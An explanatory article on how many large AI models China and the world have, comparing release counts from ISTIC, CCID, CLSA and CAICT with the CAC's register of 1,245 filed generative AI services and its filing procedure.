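# How Many Large AI Models Are There? Counts of Chinese and Worldwide Models and of China's Registered Generative AI Services

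## Large models, AI services and the "hundred-model war"

A large model (大模型) is an AI system that has a very large number of adjustable internal values and is trained on broad data to serve many purposes. The best-known examples are the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Since 2023 Chinese institutes, brokers and regulators have published widely differing totals of the country's large models. Researchers listed 79 in May 2023. In July 2025 the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai put the number at 1,509, out of 3,755 worldwide, according to China Daily's *China tops global AI development with 1,509 large models* (2025). At the end of October 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, had 1,245 generative AI services on its list.

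All three figures are cited as the number of Chinese large models. The 79 were announced models above a certain size. The 1,509 were models released up to that date, and the 1,245 are products offered to the public, several of which may run on the same model. The apparent decline to 1,245, after the rise from 79 to 1,509, comes from switching from counting models to counting products.

### Models, versions and services

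A model's size is usually measured by its number of parameters, the values set during training, but there is no agreed point at which a model becomes "large". The 79 models on the May 2023 list each had more than 1 billion parameters, according to China Daily's *【双语财讯】中国人工智能大模型呈现蓬勃发展态势* (2023). Chen (2025), a competition lawyer at Nankai University, gives a range from billions to trillions. In late 2023, most publicly downloadable Chinese language models had between 6 and 13 billion parameters, compared with 175 billion for ChatGPT, according to figures in the South China Morning Post's *Chinese tech companies' frenzy over AI large language models*. If the May 2023 list had set its minimum at 10 billion, it would probably have excluded many of these.

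The Chinese term 大模型 is also broader than its usual English translation, "large language model" (LLM). An LLM works with text, while 大模型 also includes models for images or video and "multimodal" models that handle several kinds of data at once. According to *人工智能大模型*, a 2023 essay in the Hong Kong journal *Twenty-First Century*, writers at the time disagreed about the exact definition but broadly accepted that it covered both language and multimodal models. English-language reports often omit this distinction. For example, Reuters' *Baidu CEO warns China's rush to develop AI models risks wasting resources* describes the 79 large models as 79 large language models.

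A foundation model is a model trained from scratch on broad data, on which other models and products are built. A derivative model is a foundation model that has been trained further, for instance on medical texts, or modified in some other way. Making one usually costs far less than starting from scratch. Sources differ on whether derivatives count as large models in their own right. The *Twenty-First Century* essay gives "foundation model" as the English for 大模型, which, taken strictly, would exclude a model adapted for medicine. Chen's definition would include it, because it divides large models into general ones, which serve as a base, and industry and vertical ones, which serve a sector or a narrower field. The choice of definition affects totals. In September 2023 The Japan Times reported at least 130 Chinese LLMs and, in addition, dozens of industry-specific ones linked to their makers'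 core models.

Developers also release models in families and update them in numbered versions. At the Shanghai conference in July 2024, StepFun, a start-up founded in April 2023, presented a trillion-parameter language model (Step-2), a multimodal model (Step-1.5V) and an image generator (Step-1X), as Jerry Chen reported in *Baidu CEO slams China's 'War of a Hundred Models' as resource-wasting*. These could be counted as one family or three models, and each new version could be counted as another model.

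A service is the product people use, such as a chatbot or a writing assistant. It runs on a model, but services and models do not match one to one. For example, in 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government research institute, measured how well 11 Chinese cloud platforms delivered DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the company DeepSeek. It published the results in *人工智能产业发展研究报告（2025年）* (2026). Ten of the 11 platforms belonged to other companies, including Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, which have models of their own.

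The number of large models depends heavily on what is counted. In a hypothetical case, a company trains one model, Heron, from scratch, then turns it into a chat version, a reasoning version and two compressed versions for phones and cars. A count of foundation models would include only Heron, while a count of named releases would include all five. If fifteen other firms, including a bank and a hospital group, train Heron further on their own data and announce the results under their own names, the count of named releases rises to twenty, although only one model was trained from scratch. If the company also offers the public a chatbot and a writing assistant that both use the chat version, a count of services rises by two, but the number of models stays the same.

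### The rush after ChatGPT

Chinese laboratories were building large models well before ChatGPT. *Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape*, a review from April 2023, covers 26 models that government, industry and universities jointly supported. BIIA's *China year in review AI race turns to drumming up adoption* cites a count by the consultancy CCID of some 130 LLMs that companies, universities and institutes launched between 2019 and July 2023. Of these, 64 came out in the first seven months of 2023, so about half predate that year's rush of releases.

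OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and within two months it had 100 million active users. Neither ChatGPT nor Google's rival Bard was officially available in mainland China, which left a large home market open. Gao (2023) lists the first launches in *百模大战”抢滩智慧未来*, a report in Shanghai's Xinmin Evening News. The search company Baidu presented its chatbot Ernie Bot on 16 March 2023. Alibaba began testing Tongyi Qianwen with businesses on 7 April, the computer-vision company SenseTime presented a set of models on 10 April, and the speech-technology company iFlytek held its launch on 6 May. Caixin Global's *Meituan enters open source AI race with LongCat model* (2025) reports that Wang Huiwen, a co-founder of the delivery company Meituan, pledged $50 million to build "China's OpenAI" and later withdrew for health reasons.

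The rush soon became known as the "hundred-model war" (百模大战). It is unknown who first used the phrase. Colville's *Hundred Model War*, a dictionary entry for the China Media Project, traces it to a March 2023 episode of the specialist podcast OneMoreAI, which Colville calls one of the earliest mentions. It also appeared in the headline of Gao's article of 3 July. The Japan Times credited the phrase to a senior Tencent executive, but he used it later than both. Ye (2023) reported in *China's Tencent debuts large language AI model, says open for enterprise use* that Jiang Jie, a Tencent vice president, said "A war of a hundred models has begun" when the company launched its Hunyuan model on 7 September 2023.

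Colville links the phrase "hundred-model war" to the Hundred Regiments Offensive (百团大战), a Communist campaign of 1940 against the Japanese army whose Chinese name differs by a single character. Gao compares it with the "thousand-group war" (千团大战), the fight among group-buying websites in the early years of the mobile internet. Very few of those websites lasted, so the comparison implies that few AI models will either. An entrepreneur on the podcast made the same prediction: "ultimately a few [strong models] will come out." State media used the phrase enthusiastically, and it appeared in a list of the top ten buzzwords of 2023 on the state broadcaster CCTV.

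Organisations had several reasons to build their own models instead of using somebody else's. One was national self-reliance. Gao describes a consensus that China had to make its own large models, and Liu Qingfeng, the chairman of iFlytek, argued that the work had to rest on a platform under Chinese control. Another was profit, because whoever built the model that the country adopted stood to make a fortune. Lin (2023), in *"Chinese-Style" OpenAI's "Crazy" 200 Days*, spoke to founders of traditional manufacturing companies who found AI suppliers too expensive and hoped to learn their methods and then set up their own teams. Others feared looking inactive. An entrepreneur told Initium Media in 2024 that, with AI being discussed at every industry summit, people reason that "if I don't do it, it will look like I'm not very active."

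Models brought research institutes recognition. Zidong Taichu, a model for text, images and sound by the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation and Huawei, won the top prize at the Shanghai conference in 2022. The Shanghai AI Laboratory released a language model on the first day of the 2023 university entrance exams, with results that put it ahead of ChatGPT on several Chinese exams. Local governments wanted an AI industry, and Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen all issued measures to support one. Yu Linwei, deputy head of Shanghai's Xuhui district, promised full support to local firms developing models for games, medicine, finance and retail.

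### Waste or useful competition

Robin Li, Baidu's chief executive, became the best-known critic of the rush. At a forum in Shenzhen in November 2023, Li said that Chinese developers had released 238 large models by October, up from 79 in June, but that these had led to hardly any successful applications. China needed a million AI applications, Li said, but "we don't need 100 big models." Li compared large models to operating systems, of which the world needs only a few because everybody else writes programs for them. Li also objected to companies and cities hoarding chips and building computing centres to train models from scratch. Li thought their models would have too few parameters and too little data to develop "emergent abilities", the capacity to take on a new task from a few prompts, wasting the computing power. At the Shanghai conference in July 2024, Li again criticised the hundred-model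 war, this time by name, but conceded that foundation models had let China catch up with the leading edge.

Li had an interest in the matter, since a country with few foundation models and a million applications would suit the owner of one of those models. In the Shenzhen speech, Li claimed that developers called Baidu's model more often than the other 200 combined. But people with less at stake made similar observations. At a forum in Shanghai in mid-2023, an entrepreneur who was building a large model said that the dozen or so language models of the previous months were all very similar. SenseTime had by then disclosed little more than ten customers for its own model, as Lin reported. According to Colville, China had over 300 LLMs by mid-2024, but government statisticians thought only about 100 were substantial enough to compete with ChatGPT.

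The case for the rush was that nobody could know in advance which developers would succeed, and that with many entrants, competition in the market would show which ones did. The Global Times, a state newspaper, added in October 2023 that hundreds of models would bring AI into different industries and drive innovation there. This second argument works better for derivative models than for foundation models. A hospital and a steelworks may well need different models, but they do not necessarily each have to train one from scratch, the practice Li called a waste.

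In May 2024 the competition turned into a price war. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, began charging 0.0008 yuan per 1,000 tokens for its best Doubao model, which it said was 99% below the industry average for business customers. (Tokens are the pieces of text that a model processes; 1,000 of them make about 750 English words.) *The race to lead China's AI sector heats up* (Lim, 2024) reports that Alibaba cut some prices by up to 97% on 21 May, and that hours later Baidu made two of its lighter models free for businesses. The next day iFlytek cut its price to 0.021 yuan per 1,000 tokens, still about 26 times ByteDance's price.

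Both camps could cite these price cuts as evidence. Colville saw them as a sign that the products were too similar, since firms whose products hardly differ have little but price to compete on. People's Daily Online called the cuts a "Hundred Model Price War" and welcomed them as a test of companies' ability to innovate and run a business. Customers gained in either case, but smaller developers probably lost out because they had no cloud or advertising business to pay for a model that they now had to sell for next to nothing.

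### Fewer developers

Investors had warned of a shakeout as early as September 2023. In its industry report of January 2026, CAICT described one, finding that markedly fewer companies were still actively developing foundation models and releasing products. It gave no figure for the decline. Lü (2026), reporting the following summer in *中国大模型进化*, quotes Zhang Fa'en, chief scientist of the AI company AInnovation, who also saw the industry separating into layers, with the great majority of firms building applications and a very few at the top working on the underlying models.

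The start-ups from the rush now have different priorities. StepFun, Moonshot AI (the maker of the Kimi models) and the somewhat older Zhipu still put foundation models first. ModelBest makes small models that run on phones and in cars. 01.AI, founded by the investor Kai-Fu Lee, sells AI to industrial customers and took orders worth 500 million yuan in 2025. Some new companies are still entering the field. Meituan, which survived the group-buying war, published its first LongCat model in 2025. In June 2026 it released a trillion-parameter version trained on a cluster of 50,000 Chinese-made chips, according to The Standard's *China's Meituan says new AI model trained on domestic chips*.

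Both sides of the dispute over the rush expected the field to thin, so the thinning does not settle it. Li wanted a handful of foundation models with many applications built on them, and the industry has moved towards that. The defenders expected competition to pick the winners, and they can point out that Chinese prices per token are among the lowest in the world and that Stanford University's AI Index, which Lü cites, put the best American model's lead at only 2.7% in March 2026. The two sides still disagree about whether a smaller field would have produced the same few strong developers while using fewer chips and less electricity. StepFun is some evidence against Li's view, because it was founded in the middle of the rush and is still training foundation models three years later. Reports of Li's two speeches give no estimate of how much computing power was wasted, so there is little to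 weigh against the gains.

The supply of products called large models has not shrunk, even though there are fewer serious developers. The Shanghai conference of July 2026 announced 261 of them for its exhibition halls alone. A running total of releases cannot fall in any case, because models stay in it after their developers have given up.

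## Counts compiled from announced models

Most totals of Chinese large models are release counts, which researchers compile by adding up the models they find in public announcements. Developers do not apply to be included, so the total depends on how thoroughly the researchers search and what they count as a large model.

### The 79 models of May 2023

The figure of 79 comes from the *China AI Large Model Map Research Report*, which came out on 28 May 2023 at the Zhongguancun Forum, a technology conference in Beijing. The Institute of Scientific and Technical Information of China (ISTIC) compiled the report with a research centre for new-generation AI and some partner institutes. ISTIC and the centre both belong to the Ministry of Science and Technology, and Zhao Zhiyun, who headed both, led the team.

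According to the overseas edition of People's Daily, the team used public information to count released models with at least 1 billion parameters. The Chinese text in China Daily adds that the figure is based on "incomplete statistics" (据不完全统计), a stock phrase for a count that has probably missed something. Cheng (2023), in *China making headway in large-scale AI models*, kept this caveat by writing "at least 79", but Li and Baptista omitted it in *China launched 79 AI large language models since 2020, says report*, a Reuters story that other outlets reprinted.

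Language models were the most common on the list, followed by multimodal models, while vision and speech had only a few each. The size threshold may partly explain the gap, since vision and speech models of the time tended to have fewer parameters. The ISTIC report also describes specialised large models for drug development, remote sensing and weather forecasting, so it does not limit the term to general-purpose systems.

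Teams in 14 provinces and cities were developing large models, most of them in Beijing and Guangdong. Press reports agree that Guangdong had 20 models but differ on Beijing's number. Cheng gives 38, while *Beijing, Guangdong Lead China's R&D of Large Language Models, Report Shows* (Zhang, 2023) gives 28. China Daily's Chinese text, which includes the caveat and the threshold, also gives 38, so the 28 is probably a one-digit error. If Beijing had 38 models, it had almost half of the list, and Beijing and Guangdong together had nearly three-quarters.

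### China and the United States, year by year

ISTIC also counted American models. Li and Baptista reported the number of releases in each year, from which the running totals follow:

| Year | China | United States | China, running total | United States, running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 2 | 11 | 2 | 11 |
| 2021 | 30 | 30 | 32 | 41 |
| 2022 | 28 | 37 | 60 | 78 |
| 2023, to late May | 19 | 18 | 79 | 96 |

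The count comes to 79 Chinese models and about 100 American ones. China matched the United States in 2021 and led by one model in the first five months of 2023, but its cumulative total was never higher.

Some headlines wrongly put China ahead, including VOI's *More Than US, China Launched 79 Major Language Models*. The article under that headline gave the same yearly figures and included a quotation that the United States had "always" ranked first. The mistake probably came from taking China's 19-to-18 lead in early 2023 as the overall result. The French journalist 塔兹鲁特 correctly wrote in *法媒:人工智能大模型,中国3年发布79个* that only the United States had done better over the three years. Zhao had made the same point at the forum, and Global Times' *30 large-language models on display at 2023 WAIC* (2023) repeated it that July.

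### What a threshold of 1 billion parameters lets in

In 2023 the threshold kept out small research models but admitted systems of very different sizes, each counted as one model in its country's total. ChatGLM-6B, a Tsinghua University model that Zhang names as one of the most influential open-source models on the list, has about 6 billion parameters. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion.

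Models have since grown so much that the threshold excludes very few of them. CAICT reports that Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max-Preview and Ant Group's Ling-1T have all reached about a trillion parameters, a thousand times the minimum. It also notes that Nvidia's Project DIGITS, a hand-sized computer, can run a model with 200 billion parameters.

A size threshold also does not separate foundation models from derivatives. Further training changes the values of a model's parameters but usually not their number. If a hospital adapts a 7-billion-parameter model to medical records, the result is another 7-billion-parameter model, which meets the threshold if the original did. This hardly mattered in 2020, when there were few models to adapt, but it matters much more now that developers give away models with several hundred billion parameters.

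The research institute Epoch AI applies a stricter test, tracking models trained with large amounts of computing power. It lists only about two Chinese models by the end of 2021, compared with ISTIC's 32.

### Two counts of 130

Two other counts from 2023 both came to about 130 Chinese models. The brokerage CLSA, whose count The Japan Times reported in September, put China's share of the world total at 40% and the American share at 50%. CCID counted Chinese models launched from 2019 to July 2023. The 64 launched in the first seven months of 2023 made up 67% of launches worldwide in that period, according to Caixin's *Year in Review* (2023).

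These percentages, and a similar one from ISTIC, can be used to estimate the world totals behind the counts. Zhao said China and the United States together had more than 80% of the world's large models. ISTIC's figures for the two countries add up to 175, so its world total must have been below 219 and China's share between 36% and 45%. CLSA's 130 models at 40% imply a world total of about 325, including about 163 American models. CCID's 64 launches at 67% imply about 96 launches worldwide in the first seven months of 2023, about 32 of them outside China.

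CCID's and ISTIC's counts nearly agree up to the end of 2022. Subtracting the 64 launches of 2023 from CCID's 130 leaves about 66 for 2019 to 2022, and ISTIC counted 60 for 2020 to 2022. Their counts diverge in 2023, when ISTIC found 19 Chinese models by late May and CCID found 64 by the end of July. If both used the same counting rule, Chinese developers launched 45 models in about two months, after 19 in the previous five. This is possible because the rush to release models was then at its height, but CCID may also have included smaller models or found ones that ISTIC missed.

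CLSA's American figure is much harder to reconcile with the other two counts. ISTIC counted 78 American models as of the end of 2022. Even if all 32 or so of the non-Chinese launches that CCID's figures imply for January to July 2023 were American, the total would only have reached 110. The other 53 models in CLSA's count would have had to appear in August and September. CLSA almost certainly counted American models that ISTIC had left out. It probably counted Chinese models more broadly too, even though its 130 apparently left out the industry-specific models that ISTIC accepted.

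Counts rose from 79 in May to 130 in the summer. Some of the 51 extra models were new, but others had probably existed in May without being on ISTIC's list, so the rise does not measure how many models China added in those months.

### From 1,328 to 3,755 worldwide

A year later the totals were several times higher. On 2 July 2024 CAICT published a white paper on the global digital economy that put the number of models worldwide at 1,328. China had 36% of them, second to the United States, according to Xinhua's *China home to over one-third of world's AI large language models* (2024). That is about 478 Chinese models (471 to 485, allowing for rounding).

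Xinhua's English text calls the models "large language models", but the Chinese text in China Daily's *【双语财讯】报告:中国人工智能大模型数量全球占比36%* (2024) uses the broader term 大模型 ("large models"), so the total presumably included vision and multimodal models. This may help explain why Colville's figure for the same summer was lower, at just over 300 Chinese LLMs.

By the Shanghai conference of July 2025, China had moved into first place, with 1,509 models out of 3,755. CGTN's *China tops global AI model count with over 1,500 large models released* (2025) attributes these figures only to information presented at the conference, while naming CAICT as the source of the company statistics in the same article. China Daily makes the same distinction. The model counts are usually attributed to CAICT, which is still the likeliest source because it published the previous year's total, but comparing the two years'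 totals assumes that the same people applied the same counting rule.

On that assumption, the world total grew by a factor of 2.8 in about 13 months. The Chinese total grew by a factor of 3.2, and the total for all other countries by a factor of 2.6. China contributed about 1,031 of the 2,427 additional models, or 42%, which raised its share of the world total from 36% to 40%.

| Compiler | Date | Chinese models | World total | Chinese share | First place |
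|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISTIC | May 2023 | 79 | under 219* | 36–45%* | United States |
| CCID | July 2023 | about 130 | – | – | – |
| CLSA | September 2023 | at least 130 | about 325* | 40% | United States |
| CAICT | July 2024 | about 478* | 1,328 | 36% | United States |
| Shanghai conference | July 2025 | 1,509 | 3,755 | 40%* | China |

\* Calculated from the other published figures.

China's share has changed far less than the totals. A looser definition raises every country's count, but shares stay the same if all the counts rise by about the same proportion. China's move past the United States into first place is less certain, because the press reports of 2024 and 2025 give no American figure. In 2024 the United States had more than China's 478 models and at most 850, the number left after subtracting China's from the total. In 2025 it had fewer than China's 1,509, but the reports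 don't show how many fewer.

The 2025 ranking implies that at least 738 models came from countries other than China and the United States, if the United States had at most 1,508. ISTIC's 80% statement implies that those countries had fewer than 44 in 2023. A rise from 44 to 738 in two years would be 17-fold, which suggests that the later count covered these countries more thoroughly or accepted more kinds of model.

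The same press reports do not mention a minimum size or how the compilers treated new versions and derivatives. The Chinese authorities had no settled classification either. CAICT's industry report of January 2026 includes a standard for classifying and grading large models among the key standards of 2025, but lists it with a project number, as work in progress.

That report gives no newer total, although it runs to almost 70 pages and counts many other things, including AI companies and cloud platforms that offer models. CAICT's figures of August 2026, reported in *中国信通院：2025年中国人工智能产业规模超1.2万亿元 同比增40%* (许, 2026), include more than 6,600 Chinese AI companies and an industry worth over 1.2 trillion yuan, but no number of models. The July 2025 figure of 1,509 is still the one in circulation, well over a year later.

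### New models or a wider definition

The Chinese total rose 19-fold in the 26 months between ISTIC's list and the Shanghai figure. Part of this growth was certainly real. The Shanghai conference had about 30 LLMs on display in July 2023, from Chinese and foreign companies, according to Global Times, and it announced 261 large models for its halls in July 2026, almost nine times as many. These counts depend little on how anyone defines a large model, though they can also rise because the organisers add stands.

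Another check on these counts is the pace of releases they imply. Robin Li's figures of 79 models in June 2023 and 238 in October work out to about 40 new Chinese models a month during the rush. The rise from 238 in October to 478 in July 2024 is about 27 a month, and the rise from there to 1,509 in July 2025 is about 79 a month. The date of the 478 figure is uncertain because the company statistics published with it refer to the end of March 2024. If the model total does too, the last two rates become roughly 48 and 64. Either way, the pace after mid-2024 was well above the pace during the rush, although fewer firms were then developing foundation models.

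New companies cannot account for the increase in models. CAICT reported about 4,500 Chinese AI companies in early 2024 and just over 5,100 in mid-2025, an increase of about 13%, while the number of models more than tripled. The ratio rose from about one model for every nine companies to one for every three or four. Either companies were releasing many more models each, or the compilers had begun to include models they would previously have left out.

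The American figures suggest that the definition widened, at least between 2023 and 2024. ISTIC found 18 American models in the first five months of 2023, fewer than four a month. To get from ISTIC's total of 96 to more than 478 by July 2024, American developers would have had to release at least 29 a month, about eight times as many. Even with the American AI boom that followed ChatGPT, an eightfold acceleration is hard to believe. CLSA's higher American figure of September 2023 also suggested that ISTIC's list was narrow. If CAICT counted American models more broadly than ISTIC did, it probably counted Chinese ones more broadly too, so some of the rise from 79 to 478 comes from the change of compiler.

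The count could have tripled between 2024 and 2025 without a change of definition, because a count that includes derivatives rises steeply once they become cheap to make. CAICT describes start-ups using open models such as Llama 2 and Baichuan to build specialised tools, including Lawyer-LLaMA for legal work and EduChat for teaching. Good Chinese models to build on also became much easier to find. By CAICT's figures, the share of fine-tuned models based on a Chinese open model rose from 10% in February 2024 to 60% in August 2025. Large organisations contributed models too. Huanxin (焕新), a Chinese platform for sharing models, offers 78 industry models from state-owned enterprises alone, one fewer than ISTIC found in the whole country in 2023.

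The number of products called large models probably did grow several times over, and most of the growth after 2024 probably came from new versions and derivatives. The published total of 1,509 has no breakdown, so the number trained from scratch is unknown.

The compilers must still have left out many models. By March 2026, developers had made more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face, the largest international platform for sharing models, according to *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026). CAICT counted 405,000 models on Chinese sharing platforms at the end of 2025. Many of these are small, foreign or near-copies of one another, but if the compilers had included just one in a hundred, the Chinese total would have been about 4,000.

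## The register of China's internet regulator

A company usually needs an entry on the CAC's list before it can offer the Chinese public a chatbot or an image generator, so the CAC does not have to search for models. Unlike the figure of 1,509, the total of 1,245 is based on a written entry rule and a public list, but it includes only the services that the rule covers.

### Which services have to file

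The CAC and six other government bodies issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* on 10 July 2023, and the Measures took effect on 15 August. They apply to anyone who uses generative AI to offer text, images, audio, video or similar content to the public in mainland China. Article 17 requires these providers to carry out a security assessment and file if their service has "public opinion attributes or the capacity for social mobilisation".

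That phrase predates ChatGPT and appears in the title of the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Provisions on the Security Assessment of Internet-based Information Services* (2018). The Interim Measures do not define it. The CAC evidently reads it broadly, since its list includes AI features on phones, even though these usually answer one person at a time.

The Measures do not apply to companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. A bank, for example, can train a model to summarise its own loan documents without filing the model with the regulator. It is less clear whether the Measures cover sales to other businesses. Under Article 22, a firm that offers its model through an API, an interface that lets other software call the model, is a provider, but the Measures do not specify when business customers count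 as "the public".

Where no other law sets a penalty, the authorities can warn a provider, order it to correct the problem and, in serious cases, suspend the service. App stores can also stop users from getting a service. Xie and Zhao, of the law firm Han Kun, report in *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* (2023) that on 31 July 2023, two weeks before the Measures took effect, a leading app store announced the removal of nearly 100 apps offering ChatGPT-related services because they lacked the permits required in China.

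### One service from application to publication

Guangzhou's city government sets out the procedure in a guide for local companies, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*. A company that has trained a model and wants to open a chatbot to the public first reports to the provincial office of the CAC and receives a form. It then carries out its own assessment of the chatbot and submits the form with a security assessment report, its user agreement and privacy policy, the rules its data labellers follow, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. It must also describe its training data and explain how the algorithm works.

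The company also supplies two kinds of test account, one with its additional content filters on and one without them, so officials can see what the model produces on its own.

The yardstick for the assessment is the national standard GB/T 45654-2025, which its drafters wrote partly to support filing and which took effect on 1 November 2025. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek were among the organisations that drafted it. The standard lists 31 risks, which include inciting the overthrow of the state, discrimination, leaking trade secrets and giving unreliable answers in fields such as medicine. The provider needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering all of them. The main pass marks are as follows:

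| What the assessors check | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Answers free of the 31 risks | 1,000 questions by hand and 1,000 by software | 90% in each |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 | at least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 | at most 5% refused |
| Training data free of illegal or harmful content | 4,000 items by hand and 10% of the data by software, for each type of data | 96% by hand, 98% by software |

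The questions the model should answer cover subjects such as China's political system, ethnic groups, history and national heroes, so a chatbot that avoids every sensitive topic would also fail.

The provincial office reviews the documents and runs its own tests. If the chatbot fails, the company corrects the paperwork or changes the model and tries again. If it passes, the provincial office sends the application to the national CAC, which repeats the review and does a technical assessment. If the chatbot fails at this stage, the company must file a new application. If it passes, the company receives a filing number and the CAC adds the service to its public list. When the CAC first published the list, on 2 April 2024, each entry gave the model's name, the filing organisation, its territory and the filing number, according to DataGuidance's *China*.

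None of these checks requires a model to meet a minimum size, such as ISTIC's threshold of 1 billion parameters, or the company to have trained it from scratch. Article 7 of the Interim Measures requires providers to use foundation models from lawful sources, which implies that some providers build on other people's models.

### Registration and the older algorithm register

An application that directly calls a filed model, through an API or otherwise, can use a simpler process called registration (登记), which the local office of the CAC handles. According to the Guangzhou guide, the applicant does not have to submit a security assessment report and receives a "launch number" instead of a filing number.

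Every registered application uses a model that has already been filed. Adding the 955 registrations at the end of October 2026 to the 1,245 filings gives 2,200 products, but the registrations add no new models. A company that trains a filed model further, rather than using it unchanged, probably has to file the result instead of registering it. If so, the filing total includes derivative models.

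Algorithm filing is an older procedure with a separate register. It is based on rules for recommendation algorithms from March 2022 and rules from January 2023 for "deep synthesis", the use of algorithms to generate or alter text, images, sound or video. The deep-synthesis rules require both service providers and the firms that supply their technology to file, according to *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026), a later Han Kun overview by Xie, Ren and Zhou.

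This register lists algorithms, so one chatbot can have an entry here and another on the CAC's list of services, and its technology supplier may have a third. The paperwork is also lighter: a letter of commitment, a statement on how the company manages algorithm security, a self-assessment and a description for publication. The algorithm rules give a provider ten working days after launch to file, whereas the Guangzhou guide describes large-model filing as a filing for launch.

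The two procedures are easy to confuse because Article 17 of the Interim Measures mentions only a security assessment and algorithm filing. Xie and Zhao analysed the duty in those terms in August 2023. By 2026, Xie, Ren and Zhou were describing a security assessment followed by "filing or registration" of the generative AI service. The Measures do not mention registration, so the CAC evidently developed the present two-track system after they took effect.

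### Filing or approval

The press often calls a filed service "approved", as in the China Daily headline *Apple Intelligence approved for China, Cook says in Shanghai* (2026). Article 17 of the Interim Measures instead uses the word for filing (备案), and Article 23 deals separately with services that need an administrative licence under other laws.

Legal scholars disagree about how to classify a filing. Liu, a law student at Southwest University of Political Science and Law, reviews the dispute over algorithm filing in *算法推荐服务提供者备案义务的困境检视与制度完善* (2025) and argues for treating it as a "factual" administrative act, in which the authority takes note of information but does not grant a right.

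Liu's reading fits the algorithm register, where a company can file after launch, but it fits large-model filing poorly. In large-model filing, officials at two levels test the service, either level can reject it, and only a service that passes gets a number. The Guangzhou guide uses the word 审批 ("examine and approve") for the provincial stage. "Approved" is therefore a fair description of the effect, if not of the legal form. But the approval covers a particular service and mainly concerns the safety of its content, so it is not evidence that the model is powerful or that the government recommends it.

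### From 8 services to 1,245

The first eight services completed filing in August 2023. The table gives the totals since then, with the additions since the previous row.

| End of | Filings | Added | Registrations | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | 8 | – | – | – |
| December 2023 | 64 | 56 | – | – |
| March 2024 | 117 | 53 | – | – |
| August 2024 | 188 | 71 | – | – |
| December 2024 | 302 | 114 | 105 | – |
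| March 2025 | 346 | 44 | – | – |
| June 2025 | 439 | 93 | 233 | 128* |
| August 2025 | 538 | 99 | 263 | 30 |
| October 2025 | 611 | 73 | 306 | 43 |
| December 2025 | 748 | 137 | 435 | 129 |
| February 2026 | 796 | 48 | 481 | 46 |
| April 2026 | 868 | 72 | 530 | 49 |
| June 2026 | 988 | 120 | 598 | 68 |
| August 2026 | 1,112 | 124 | 731 | 133 |
| October 2026 | 1,245 | 133 | 955 | 224 |

\* Since December 2024.

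The totals for December 2023 and for August and December 2024 come from a CAC report that Cui (2025) summarises in *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges*. Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List* also gives 302 filings for December 2024, 238 of them new that year, which leaves the 64 from 2023. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives 446 new filings and 330 new registrations for 2025. Subtracting these from the end-of-2025 totals of 748 and 435 gives the same December 2024 totals of 302 filings and 105 registrations. MLex describes the 748 as filings since April 2024, when the CAC first published the list, but the total includes earlier ones.

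For 2025, the March figure comes from Xinhua's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025), the June figures from MLex's *China registers 439 generative AI services under interim rules, says Internet regulator* (2025), and the August figures from the China Internet Network Information Center's *生成式人工智能应用发展报告（2025）*. GMT8 Press' *State Internet Information Office* (2025) dates the October totals to 1 November. Its count of 35 new registrations is the only figure inconsistent with the others, since the totals before and after imply 43.

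The 2026 figures are fully consistent. The February totals come from Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services*. For March and April, Digital Policy Alert gives only the additions, but adding them produces totals of 868 and 530, which agree with the June figures in *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026), from the business news outlet Yicai (第一财经). Yicai also reported the August totals, in *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026). The October totals are in the CAC's latest notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), published on 20 November. The CAC now publishes figures every two months, so the next are due in January 2027.

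Each 2026 total equals the previous total plus the new entries, so the CAC does not appear to subtract services that close. Article 17 requires providers to cancel filings, and in a market this crowded some services have probably closed. The total is therefore probably cumulative, as the CAC's wording (累计, "cumulatively") suggests. If so, 1,245 is the number of services that have ever completed filing, and the number still running is unknown.

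The CAC added filings faster in 2026, with 497 in the first ten months, or about 50 a month, compared with 446 in all of 2025, or about 37 a month. The increase may reflect more launches, faster reviews or stricter enforcement, because the figures record when the paperwork was complete. They also vary too much from month to month to track launches closely. The CAC added 137 filings in the last two months of 2025 and only 48 in the next two, which included the Spring Festival holiday.

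Registrations are growing even faster, with 520 in the first ten months of 2026 after 330 in all of 2025. The ratio of registrations to filings rose from about one to three at the end of 2024 to about three to four by October 2026. This fits Zhang Fa'en's observation that most firms now build applications on other companies' models. But local offices also process registrations in large batches. Beijing announced 106 at once in November 2026, according to a headline in 第一财经's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026). If the CAC counted that batch under September and October, it made up nearly half of the 224 registrations in those months.

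### Phones, companions and two cities

In July 2026 the CAC began to single out services that run on the phone. Its notice of 15 July, reproduced in 新华网's *7款提供手机端侧生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026), announced seven. 每日新闻摘录's *上线在即？Apple智能完成生成式人工智能服务备案* (2026) lists them as Apple Intelligence, Huawei's Xiaoyi, AndesGPT, Samsung's Galaxy AI, services from vivo and Xiaomi, and a Doubao model for Nubia phones. Three more followed in September and October.

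A model on a phone can work offline, where the filters on a provider's servers can't check its output. The national standard therefore requires the phone to check the output itself, for instance against a list of keywords, and to update that list when it is online. The ten phone services make up only 2% of the filings added in 2026, so they contributed very little to the faster growth.

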